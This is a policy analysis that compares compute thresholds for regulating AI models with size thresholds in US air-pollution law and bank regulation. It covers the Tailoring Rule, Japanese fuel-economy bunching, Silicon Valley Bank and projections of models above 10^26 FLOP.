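Standards for toxic pollutants require existing major sources to match roughly the average of the best-performing 12 percent of similar plants. Under EPA's 1995 "once in, always in" policy, a plant that was a major source when it first had to comply with a standard remained subject to it permanently, even if its emissions later fell below the threshold.

EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018. A 2020 rule then let a plant reclassify at any time as an "area source", the Act's term for a source of toxic pollutants below the threshold. In 2024, EPA made an exception for certain plants that emit any of seven persistent pollutants that build up in living things, such as mercury. Congress overturned the exception, and President Trump signed the resolution on 20 June 2025. EPA removed the exception from the regulations in *Congressional Review Act Revocation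 of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) and estimated that this would save industry $65.5 million a year. According to Harvard EELP's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a plant can now reclassify if it brings both its emissions and its potential to emit below the threshold.

Supporters of this change say the old policy gave companies no reward for cutting pollution. One complained in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025) that a facility would remain a major source even after investing heavily. *Is the Once in, Always in Policy Finally Dead?* (2025), a note by the law firm Williams Mullen, explains that plants can now voluntarily install controls or limit production to avoid the more expensive technology that major sources need.

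The objection is that a plant may have dropped below the threshold only because it was complying with the strict standard. Suppose a plant once emitted 40 tons of a toxic pollutant and the required controls cut this to 2 tons. If it reclassifies and accepts a limit of 9.9 tons, it may be able to run cheaper controls and emit nearly five times the 2 tons it emitted under the strict standard.

A model's training compute can't fall, so a model that crosses a fixed threshold stays above it. But its developer can use it to train a student model whose compute count starts from zero. A plant that reclassifies must at least keep its emissions low, and those emissions are the harm the law targets. A distilled student, by contrast, has a lower compute count but keeps much of the ability that made the teacher worth regulating.

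### The Tailoring Rule

The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), EPA found in 2009 that these gases threaten public health and welfare (the "endangerment finding"), and then regulated emissions from vehicles. EPA believed that once it regulated a pollutant anywhere under the Act, the pollutant also counted towards the permit thresholds of 100 and 250 tons (Davis Polk, 2026).

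Congress had chosen those numbers for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, for which 250 tons is a large amount. Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than it does of these pollutants. Natural gas gives off about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, so a boiler rated at 490,000 Btu an hour, large enough for a small apartment building, has the potential to emit 250 tons a year. A boiler about twice as powerful as a typical home furnace has the potential to emit 100 tons a year.

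EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 to nearly 82,000 a year. The number of sources needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the new permits would cost their holders $147 billion. In 2010, EPA therefore issued the Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. It planned to consider lower thresholds once regulators could handle more permits.

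In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that EPA could not require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that requiring permits for millions of small sources would be absurd, but concluded that EPA had misread "air pollutant", which did not have to include greenhouse gases in this part of the Clean Air Act. EPA could not keep its reading and avoid the absurd result by changing a numerical threshold that Congress had written. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have kept greenhouse gases in the programme and inferred an exception for small sources.

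The Court also held, by seven to two, that EPA could require the best available technology for greenhouse gases at plants that already needed a construction permit because of another pollutant. Oren (2022) agrees with this result but criticizes the reasoning. These "anyway sources" accounted for about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources. The Tailoring Rule would have covered 86 percent, so EPA could still regulate nearly all the emissions it wanted to cover, even though it lost the argument about the threshold.

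A similar rule for AI would require a developer with at least one model above the threshold to test its smaller models too. It would work as well as the rule for anyway sources only if most of the dangerous small models came from such developers. A company whose models all fell below the threshold would still be exempt.

### Who can change the number

In 2010, EPA wanted to raise a threshold that was too low. An AI regulator worried about missing models would want to lower its threshold instead, but the reasoning in *Utility Air* applies either way. A federal agency bound by a statutory threshold of 10^26 FLOP couldn't extend its rules to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP just because algorithms had improved. The agency's case would be even weaker today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

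These problems don't arise where legislators have let a regulator change the number, as the EU AI Act lets the European Commission do. Such a power can be limited to one direction. The Clean Air Act lets EPA set a threshold below 10 tons for a toxic pollutant that is especially potent or persistent, but doesn't let it set a higher one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed only increases. The Clean Air Act's approach is better suited to a first filter, because missing a dangerous source at that stage is a worse mistake than including a harmless one.

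Legislators can also write the adjustment into the statute. The ozone thresholds in the table fall from 100 tons to 10 as an area's classification worsens, without any amendment to the Act. An AI law could similarly list several compute thresholds and state when each applies.

A regulator who can't change a threshold may still have some influence over what counts towards it. *Utility Air* depended on the meaning of "air pollutant", and an AI case could depend on which operations are part of training a model. In the distillation example, including the teacher's compute on the training text multiplied the student's total by 17. That is a bigger change than most proposals to move a threshold would make, although a court would ultimately decide whether the statute allowed it.

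### Greenhouse gas rules in 2026

On 12 February 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Davis Polk, this did not repeal the permit requirements for plants, and Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* (2026) adds that EPA left its separate findings on stationary sources in place. But Trinity Consultants (2026) warns that if the repeal survives in court, greenhouse gases may stop counting for construction permits, and the 75,000-ton greenhouse gas threshold would then have no effect.

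Power plants also have separate carbon standards. On 14 September 2026, the EPA repealed most of the standards it had adopted in 2024 and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). Hassanein (2026) reported in November that the states were divided over the proposal.

The 2024 standards contained a threshold based on use. According to *Gas plant permits still include EPA's carbon rules* (Chemnick, 2026), a new gas plant would have had to capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide from 2032 unless it ran below 40 percent of its capacity. Two identical plants could therefore have faced very different requirements, depending on how much they ran.

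Such a threshold can still exempt a lot of pollution. Chemnick describes a planned 1,300-megawatt plant in Ohio that would emit 800 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At 40 percent of capacity, it would emit about 1.8 million tons a year, 24 times the 75,000-ton level. An AI law based on use would have the same weakness if a few uses of a model could do great harm.

Chemnick also found that state regulators handled the uncertainty before the repeal in different ways. Georgia and Ohio, which had both sued to stop the 2024 rule, still put numerical carbon limits into permits or draft permits. North Dakota told a new plant that it must comply, but set no limit because it expected EPA to withdraw the rule. Any threshold that an agency can easily change creates similar uncertainty. A developer planning a training run a year ahead needs some confidence about which duties will apply when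 it ends.

EPA defended the February repeal partly by arguing that the standards had achieved almost nothing. It calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperature by only about 0.037°C by 2100. The calculation may be right, but almost any single group of sources looks negligible next to the world total. Similarly, each new open model can look like a negligible change when its developer compares it only with the last one.

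### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules offer unusually clear evidence of how companies respond to a threshold. The rules divide cars into weight classes and set a lower target for each heavier class. A carmaker can therefore get an easier target by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a boundary, but further weight brings no benefit until the next boundary.

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) studied government data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which covered about 1,100 to 1,700 versions each year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups and looked for "bunching", an excess of cars at or just above the regulation's weight boundaries. They found more than twice as many cars at each boundary as at neighbouring weights.

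The government introduced a new standard with different boundaries in 2009, and the clusters moved to the new boundaries. This makes it unlikely that the clusters arose because heavier cars were popular for other reasons.

To measure the effect, Ito and Sallee estimated how many cars there would have been at each weight without the boundaries, using methods economists had developed to study taxes. They concluded that carmakers had made 10 percent of the versions on sale heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. The data didn't include sales, so this is not a share of the cars people bought. The added weight worked against the aim of saving fuel. It also made the roads more dangerous for people outside the heavier cars, a harm Ito and Sallee valued at roughly $1 billion a year.

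In the study's notation, a car with weight a must have a fuel economy e of at least

σ(a) + κ

where κ is a constant and σ falls as weight rises. Because of that slope, the rule acts as a subsidy for weight. The damage is greater when companies can change the attribute easily.

Weight-based targets did have a benefit, since a single target for all cars would have been much more expensive for makers of heavy cars. In the study's simulation, the weight-based rule did better than a single target without trading, but worse than a single target that let companies trade compliance. Ito and Sallee mention that regulators may also target an attribute because they can't observe the harm directly, but they don't model this. Since the difficulty of observing harm is the main reason for compute thresholds, their findings on avoidance are more relevant to AI than their comparison of costs and benefits.

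A developer can very easily cut training compute enough to bring a run from slightly above a threshold to below it. By the corrected loss formula, reducing a compute-optimal run from 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 raises the predicted loss by less than 0.001. Reducing a run of 10^27 FLOP to the same level raises it by about 0.02, which makes the model much worse unless the developer can compensate with distillation or a better algorithm. Some models will therefore probably cluster just below the AI thresholds, but ordinary training cuts can't bring a model down from far above a threshold without this larger drop in performance.

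Companies respond to some thresholds by changing size and to others by choosing a different location. Ito and Sallee cite a study by Sneeringer and Key, which found that livestock farms shrank to stay below a federal threshold. Becker and Henderson studied Clean Air Act rules that apply only in polluted counties and exempt small firms. They found that firms chose to locate in unregulated counties, but found no sign that firms had manipulated their size.

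Ito and Sallee could detect avoidance because the Japanese government records the weight of every car. No comparable record exists for AI models, so outsiders couldn't see a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Area sources and small engines

Businesses below the threshold for toxic pollutants are still regulated. EPA sets separate standards for many kinds of these smaller emitters, called area sources, including dry cleaners, petrol stations and car-painting shops. It can base those standards on generally available controls and working practices instead of on what the best-performing plants achieve. A petrol station that handles less than 10,000 gallons a month has to avoid spills and keep containers closed. From 10,000 gallons, it must also fill its tanks through a pipe that reaches near the bottom, which reduces fumes, and from 100,000 gallons it must also capture the vapour during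 deliveries.

States also regulate construction by minor sources. *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*, a summary by the consultancy ALL4, describes general permits and permits by rule, which apply standard conditions to a category of similar sources. In July 2026, EPA proposed changing how the public takes part in decisions on minor sources. EPA says the proposal would not change emission standards.

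Duties of this kind could suit small AI models. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1 percent of their training compute to remove text about biological threats from training data, so such filtering could count as a generally available control. A standard set of conditions could also cover the thousands of slightly modified copies of a well-known open model, without a separate assessment of each one. The category would be harder to define than dry cleaners, which a regulator can easily recognise, because the regulator may not know in advance which small models need attention.

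EPA regulates lawnmower engines at manufacture because there are too many mowers for a regulator to visit. At the EPA limit for its class, 10 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 3-kilowatt mower emits 750 grams in 25 hours at full power. It would take about 121,000 such mowers to emit 100 tons. The manufacturer tests a sample from each family of similar engines and must obtain a certificate before selling any of them. Emissions must stay within the limit for a set number of operating hours, to allow for wear.

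Small models resemble small engines more than small factories. One company makes the product and many people use it, so checking the maker is far cheaper than checking the users. The rules for small engines have no lower size limit. Testing a sample should work even better for models, because every copy of a set of parameters is identical, while manufactured engines vary slightly.

An engine test measures the harm itself under conditions close to normal use, whereas a model's danger depends on what its users want and how they change it after its release. The Clean Air Act prohibits people from removing an engine's emission controls, and EPA can enforce this against businesses that sell devices for doing so. A similar ban on removing a model's safeguards might deter companies, but it would do little to stop someone who already intends to build a weapon. EPA can also order a manufacturer to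 recall defective engines, and old engines eventually wear out, but a published model can't be recalled and doesn't wear out.

### Where the analogy fails

Emissions add up, so a regulator can calculate the most that plants below a threshold could emit in total. If 1,000 plants each emit less than 10 tons of a toxic pollutant, together they emit less than 10,000 tons. The regulator can compare this with the total from large plants and decide whether the small ones are worth regulating. Similarly, the figures in *Utility Air* showed that the disputed sources accounted for only 3 percent of emissions.

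No such limit exists for models. The combined training compute of 1,000 exempt models is a poor measure of the harm they could do, because one of them may be able to help with a biological weapon while the other 999 are harmless. A compute threshold could cover 99 percent of all training compute and still miss the model responsible for most of the risk.

A plant also has a fixed location and stops emitting when it closes. Persistent pollutants are more like open weights, since mercury remains in lakes long after the plant that released it has gone, and this was part of the case for treating them more strictly in 2024. But unlike mercury, one published model can become a million copies, and closing the company that trained it removes none of them.

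The analogy works better for closed models, which regulators can supervise throughout their use, as they do a plant with an operating permit.

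## Size thresholds in bank regulation

Banks above certain sizes face stricter rules because the failure of a large bank can damage the rest of the economy. Other firms lose the money they lent to it, and worried depositors may withdraw from other banks. A small bank's failure is usually easier to contain. Some safeguards also have high fixed costs that would heavily burden a small bank. One example is the stress test, which calculates whether a bank would survive a severe recession or market shock.

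American regulators sort banks mainly by total assets, meaning the loans, securities and cash a bank holds. Total assets are a reasonable guide to how much damage a bank's failure would do, but a poor guide to how likely the bank is to fail. The Kansas City Fed paper *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* accepts that the choice of cutoffs can be subjective.

### From one threshold to four categories

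After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Banks above $50 billion had to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, undergo regular stress tests, and plan for their own orderly failure.

In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards starting at $100 billion. It used this discretion in 2019 to create four categories. Two 2026 documents describe these categories: the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)*, a proposal to amend its capital rules, and the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*.

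| Category | Banks covered | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks with global systemic importance | A capital surcharge on top of the other rules |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Annual stress tests by the Federal Reserve and by the bank |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Annual stress tests by the Federal Reserve, tests by the bank every other year |
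| IV | $100 billion in assets | Stress tests by the Federal Reserve every two years, lighter liquidity rules |

A bank with $200 billion in assets and $80 billion in off-balance-sheet exposure, such as promises to lend, falls into Category III even though its assets are below the category's size threshold. The American AI laws have no similar second test that would cover a model below the compute threshold.

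### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 and had about $209 billion at the end of 2022. It was in Category IV. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it was selling securities and trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its review of the failure.

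The Federal Reserve also calculated how SVB would have fared if the legal changes of 2018 and 2019 had not happened.

| Requirement | Rules that applied | Rules without the changes | SVB's position under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress | No standard ratio yet | 100% of expected outflows | 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Stable funding over a year | No standard ratio yet | 100% of the required amount | Above 100% |
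| Core capital | Could exclude unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Had to include them | 10.4% of risk-weighted assets instead of 12.1% |
| Supplementary leverage ratio | None | At least 3% | Above 3% |
| Federal Reserve stress test | First one due in 2024 | Annual from 2020 | Unknown |

The liquidity shortfall was about $8 billion in December and $14 billion in February. An extra $14 billion would have covered about a third of the withdrawals on 9 March and a tenth of the two-day total that management expected. Meeting the ratio would therefore probably not have stopped the run. But SVB would have had to publish the ratio every quarter, which might have made it change course earlier.

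The evidence on capital is weaker. Even at 10.4 percent, SVB would have been well above the required 7 percent, which includes a 2.5 percent buffer. A Federal Reserve stress test might not have exposed the problem either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall, while SVB lost money because they rose. The old rules would also have required SVB to test for its own particular weaknesses, and those tests were more likely to reveal the problem.

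The old $50 billion threshold would have triggered only some of these rules, bringing earlier stress tests and stricter management of liquidity risk. The full liquidity ratio and the stricter treatment of capital applied from $250 billion in assets, which SVB never reached, or from $10 billion in foreign exposure, which it passed in 2020. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure down to avoid those two rules.

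SVB's managers made mistakes that did not depend on any threshold. They removed hedges that protected the bank against rising interest rates. When the bank failed its own liquidity tests, they changed the tests' assumptions instead of fully dealing with the risk. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating when the bank failed.

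But supervision and the threshold affected each other. The favourable ratings SVB had received as a smaller bank made its new supervisors slower to downgrade it. Supervisors also did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards early, because policymakers had told them to reduce the burden on smaller firms. The Federal Reserve concluded that higher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

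### The dispute over the cause

The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts the criticism of management and supervisors but blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog finds the report's conclusions about less assertive supervision interesting but vague.

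In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the initial findings of an independent investigation into Silicon Valley Bank's failure that she had called for in 2023. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the findings attribute the failure to risk-averse supervisors and scattered responsibility for decisions, not deregulation. As Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, this first report by the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences reassesses three earlier government reviews, so it is not much of an independent check on them.

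Neither side is neutral. Bowman wants higher thresholds. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that some observers doubted the new review would be apolitical. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, cast the only vote against the Federal Reserve's 2026 capital proposals, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The liquidity and capital figures suggest that the weaker rules contributed to the failure but were not enough to cause it alone. Supervisors already had clear warnings and acted on them too slowly.

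A compute threshold used as a first filter likewise achieves little if the regulator is slow to act on the results. The time between crossing a threshold and facing its requirements also matters. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021 and would have had its first Federal Reserve stress test three years later. The best open AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a delay of around three years would make an AI threshold nearly useless.

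### Adjusting thresholds for growth

An unchanged dollar threshold covers more banks each year as prices rise and the economy grows. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from the Financial Services Forum, an industry group, puts US economic growth since the end of 2012 at 91 percent in current dollars. At that rate, a $50 billion threshold would have grown to about $95 billion. Growth can therefore justify a threshold of about $100 billion today, but not $250 billion. SVB would have been far above the adjusted threshold.

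Banks have pressed for thresholds that adjust automatically. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* of February 2026 urged the three federal banking agencies to index the thresholds for large banks, and cited the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's recent rulemaking on indexing. In March, the Federal Reserve proposed linking certain dollar thresholds in its capital rules to consumer prices and updating them every two years.

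In October, Bowman announced plans to raise the asset thresholds for tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). In June, Risk.net's *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* estimated how many large banks could benefit from updating the thresholds for economic growth. By 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still developing a proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Congress would still have to amend any thresholds set in statute.

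Compute thresholds would be harder to index than bank size thresholds because rising spending on training is a reason to raise them and better algorithms are a reason to lower them. Banking regulators can also use government statistics on prices and output, but no official body publishes an equivalent measure of algorithmic progress.

### Banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, capped the fees they could charge shops for debit card payments, and gave a new consumer protection agency authority over them. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, found that banks began to cluster just below the threshold. According to the trade publication The MReport, 48 percent of quarterly observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets were below $10 billion in the five years before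 the Act, and 77 percent were in the five years after. The distribution between $7 billion and $9 billion showed no such shift.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the clustering to estimate what the rules cost banks. In their model, regulation acts like a tax on profits that jumps at each threshold. A bank slightly above a threshold can avoid the tax by shrinking a little, but a bank far above it would lose more by shrinking than it would save. The more expensive banks find the rules, the more of them cluster below the threshold.

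They estimated that the rules at $10 billion cost as much as a 0.41 percent tax on profits, and that those at $50 billion added 0.11 percentage points. Annual profits averaged 1.6 percent of assets, so the cost to a bank with $50 billion was

$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year.

The same calculation gives about $660,000 for a bank with $10 billion in assets. These figures are much lower than the banks' own estimates, which the banks may have inflated to win lighter rules. The method gives no costs for the period before the Act, or at round numbers without a legal threshold, so a general preference for round numbers probably doesn't explain the results.

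Most banks do not stay below the threshold permanently. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks slow their growth as they approach $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, then cross quickly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. While banks waited, their return on assets fell. When they expanded, they bought larger and riskier banks, so the threshold may itself have added some risk.

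Removing a threshold also changes what banks do. Before the 2019 reform, about 75 percent of quarterly observations of banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets were below $50 billion. The Cleveland Fed found that this clustering weakened after the reform and that banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. New clusters appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Five banks still grew past $100 billion after the reform, compared with four before, but that is too few to conclude much about growth.

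The studies suggest that even fairly cheap duties will make some AI developers stop just below a threshold. But a bank that stays below $10 billion gives up growth, while a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP can keep improving its models with better algorithms and distillation. Developers therefore have less reason to cross the threshold later, and clustering below it could last longer among models than among banks.

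### The score for globally important banks

To identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, regulators use a score designed by an international committee of banking supervisors. Size is only one of the score's five categories, each worth 20 percent.

| Category | Examples of what it measures |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms |
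| Substitutability | Payments handled and securities held for clients |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries |

The categories contain twelve indicators. For each one, a bank divides its own amount x by the global total X, then multiplies by the indicator's weight w:

score = 10,000 × the sum of w × x/X

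Scores are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2 percent of the global total for size gets 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 40 points, from that category. American regulators classify a bank as globally important at 130 points, so this bank would need 90 more from the other four categories. A bank that scored points only for size would need 6.5 percent of the global total to reach 130.

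The other categories add banks that are hard to replace. State Street, which mainly holds and administers securities for other investors, is on the American list, while U.S. Bancorp, which has considerably more assets, isn't. The EU AI Act also lists criteria besides compute for identifying systemic risk, but it doesn't assign them weights or set a threshold score.

American banks on the list calculate a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding. For this score, they multiply dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by global totals, so a bank can predict its score without knowing what other banks will do. Each score produces a capital surcharge, and the bank must hold the larger of the two.

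From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined scores fell by 3 percent under the relative method and rose by 18 percent under the fixed one. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the gap to inflation and economic growth. It proposes dividing most of the fixed method's coefficients by 1.2 and then adjusting all of them each year for economic growth. According to the Financial Services Forum, these changes would lower the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 percent.

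The Federal Reserve argues that systemic risk is relative, since a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. A relative compute threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model, would also adjust automatically. But as developers train larger models, it would eventually exempt a model that can help make a biological weapon, even though that model could do as much harm as before.

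### Shrinking at year-end

Banks calculate many of their indicators from a single day, 31 December, which gives them a reason to look smaller on that day. The Federal Reserve's proposal cites several studies that found lower indicators at year-end than at other times. In one of them, globally important American banks cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. Such temporary changes can also disrupt the markets for short-term loans between banks.

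The proposal would use averages of daily or monthly values instead. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of some asset for 240 business days and cuts its holding to $80 billion for the last ten business days of the year. Its year-end figure is $80 billion, but its daily average is $99.2 billion, so the cut barely affects its score.

Several thresholds used a company's average size over four quarters, which lags behind its actual size when the company grows quickly. If SVB grew steadily from $71 billion to $211 billion over two years, it added $17.5 billion a quarter, and its four-quarter average was about $26 billion below its actual size. The averaging delayed the stricter rules by about a quarter and a half.

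A developer can't temporarily reduce a model's training compute to stay under a threshold on a reporting date, the way it could reduce its revenue or number of users.

### Risk weights and the leverage ratio

Bank regulators use two capital ratios together. The risk-weighted ratio divides a bank's capital by its weighted assets, where the weights are low for safe assets and high for risky ones. The leverage ratio divides capital by total unweighted assets.

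Suppose a bank has $100 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $50 billion in mortgages with a weight of 50 percent, and $50 billion in business loans with a weight of 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $75 billion. If it has $5.5 billion in capital, its risk-weighted ratio is 7.3 percent, which passes a 7 percent requirement, but its leverage ratio is 2.75 percent, which fails a 3 percent requirement. The leverage requirement limits the damage if the weights are wrong or the bank exploits them.

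An AI law could set thresholds for both raw compute and compute adjusted for better algorithms, and cover any model that exceeds either one. The efficient frontier model among the four examples took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If its methods are twice as efficient as those of the reference year, its adjusted total is 10^26 FLOP, which reaches the American threshold.

The raw count would be useful in the opposite case, when an adjustment reduces a model's total. A law that adjusted for overtraining would count the earlier 42-billion-parameter model at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. The adjusted count would exempt the model from the European threshold even though it is fairly cheap to run and easy to copy, while the raw count would keep it covered.

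Adjustments can also create bad incentives, as the current score for wholesale funding shows. The score is a bank's short-term funding divided by its risk-weighted assets, multiplied by 350. A bank with $100 billion of such funding and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If it takes on riskier assets and its risk-weighted assets rise to $700 billion, it gets 50 points, although it relies on just as much unstable funding. The Federal Reserve proposes to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets.

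SVB passed both capital tests. Government-backed bonds have low risk weights because the borrower is very unlikely to default, but they still lose value when interest rates rise. Neither ratio counted the losses on bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured. Those losses were about $15 billion at the end of 2022, more than SVB's $13.7 billion of core capital.

A distilled student model could escape both compute measures in the same way. If the allowance for better algorithms were large enough to bring the student in the earlier example over the European threshold, it would also bring in many harmless models. The pairing would therefore help with efficient frontier models but not with small distilled ones.

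### Consolidated accounts

Ballew and colleagues note that holding companies can't escape the $10 billion requirements by dividing their banks into smaller ones. The same is true of most bank thresholds, because regulators look at a holding company's consolidated accounts, which treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one firm and cancel out what they owe each other. If a company owns two banks with $6 billion in assets each, and $1 billion of the first bank's assets is a loan to the second, the consolidated total is $11 billion.

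The same principle could apply to a teacher and student owned by one developer. In the distillation example, the student's total rises to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the law includes the compute used to train and run the teacher. If the developer trains ten such students on the teacher's saved outputs, adding the teacher's compute to each student counts it ten times. A consolidated total for the teacher and all ten students counts it once and comes to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

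That total is counted per developer rather than per model, so it could bring the company under the law without implying that each small student model poses systemic risk. The company would then have to find out which of its students were dangerous. However, a company with many unrelated, harmless models could reach the same total.

Consolidation doesn't work when the teacher and student have different owners. A bank consolidates only the firms it controls, and a developer that buys text from a competitor's model doesn't control the competitor. The developer also usually can't find out how much compute the competitor used. Open-weight teachers are a partial exception, because their developers sometimes publish the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

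Accounting rules also rely on each asset having an owner. When one bank sells a loan to another, the loan moves from the seller's accounts to the buyer's. But when a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the teacher keeps its capabilities, and any number of other students can be trained from it. A regulator who tracks ownership will therefore miss many of the ways capabilities spread.

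### Designation below the threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act gave regulators two ways to reach firms that the main threshold missed. Since 2018, the Federal Reserve has been able to apply stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. A council of senior regulators can also designate a financial company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve.

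Neither power has worked reliably. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had withdrawn the other three by the end of 2018. SVB was in the range where the Federal Reserve had discretion, but the Federal Reserve had chosen light standards for such banks.

The European Commission's power to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could go unused for similar reasons. The Commission would also have much less information than SVB's supervisors, who examined the bank every year and received monthly liquidity reports from January 2022, but still acted too late. Developers below the European threshold have no such reporting duties. A duty to register large training runs and report serious incidents would help.

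### Regular accounts and released models

All three comparisons depend on information that banks provide regularly. Large American banks report their systemic indicators every quarter, and outside auditors check their annual accounts. Regulators can therefore move a bank to a stricter category when it grows or changes its business. The Federal Reserve could reconstruct SVB's liquidity month by month only because the bank had already reported the data.

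A developer can calculate a model's total training compute when training ends, and that total doesn't change when users find new uses for the model or connect it to better tools. For a closed model, the law could require the provider to keep reporting on further training, heavy use and serious incidents, much as banks keep reporting to their regulators.

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can't keep reporting on it as a bank does with its balance sheet, because the developer doesn't know who is running the model, how they have modified it, or how many other models they have trained on its outputs. Unless the developer trains the model further, the last complete figures anyone can report are those from the day of its release.

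## Adjusted compute and tests of capability

Legislators who want to judge each model separately could lower the compute threshold, tie it to the largest training run, adjust it for better methods, or replace it with tests of what a model can do.

### A lower number

The simplest change would be to lower the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as McCandlish proposed. A regulator would then have to deal with more models, and several groups have tried to estimate how many.

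The projection that the Center for Data Innovation cites comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010. The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record, cost a lot to train, or have many users.

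| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The median scenario, which implied about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, looks too high so far. Epoch AI's list of the largest known models, which ends in mid-2025, includes only two above that level, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, although the median scenario assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that the scenario is too high. But developers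 rarely disclose their compute, so the true number of models above the threshold could be much higher than the known number.

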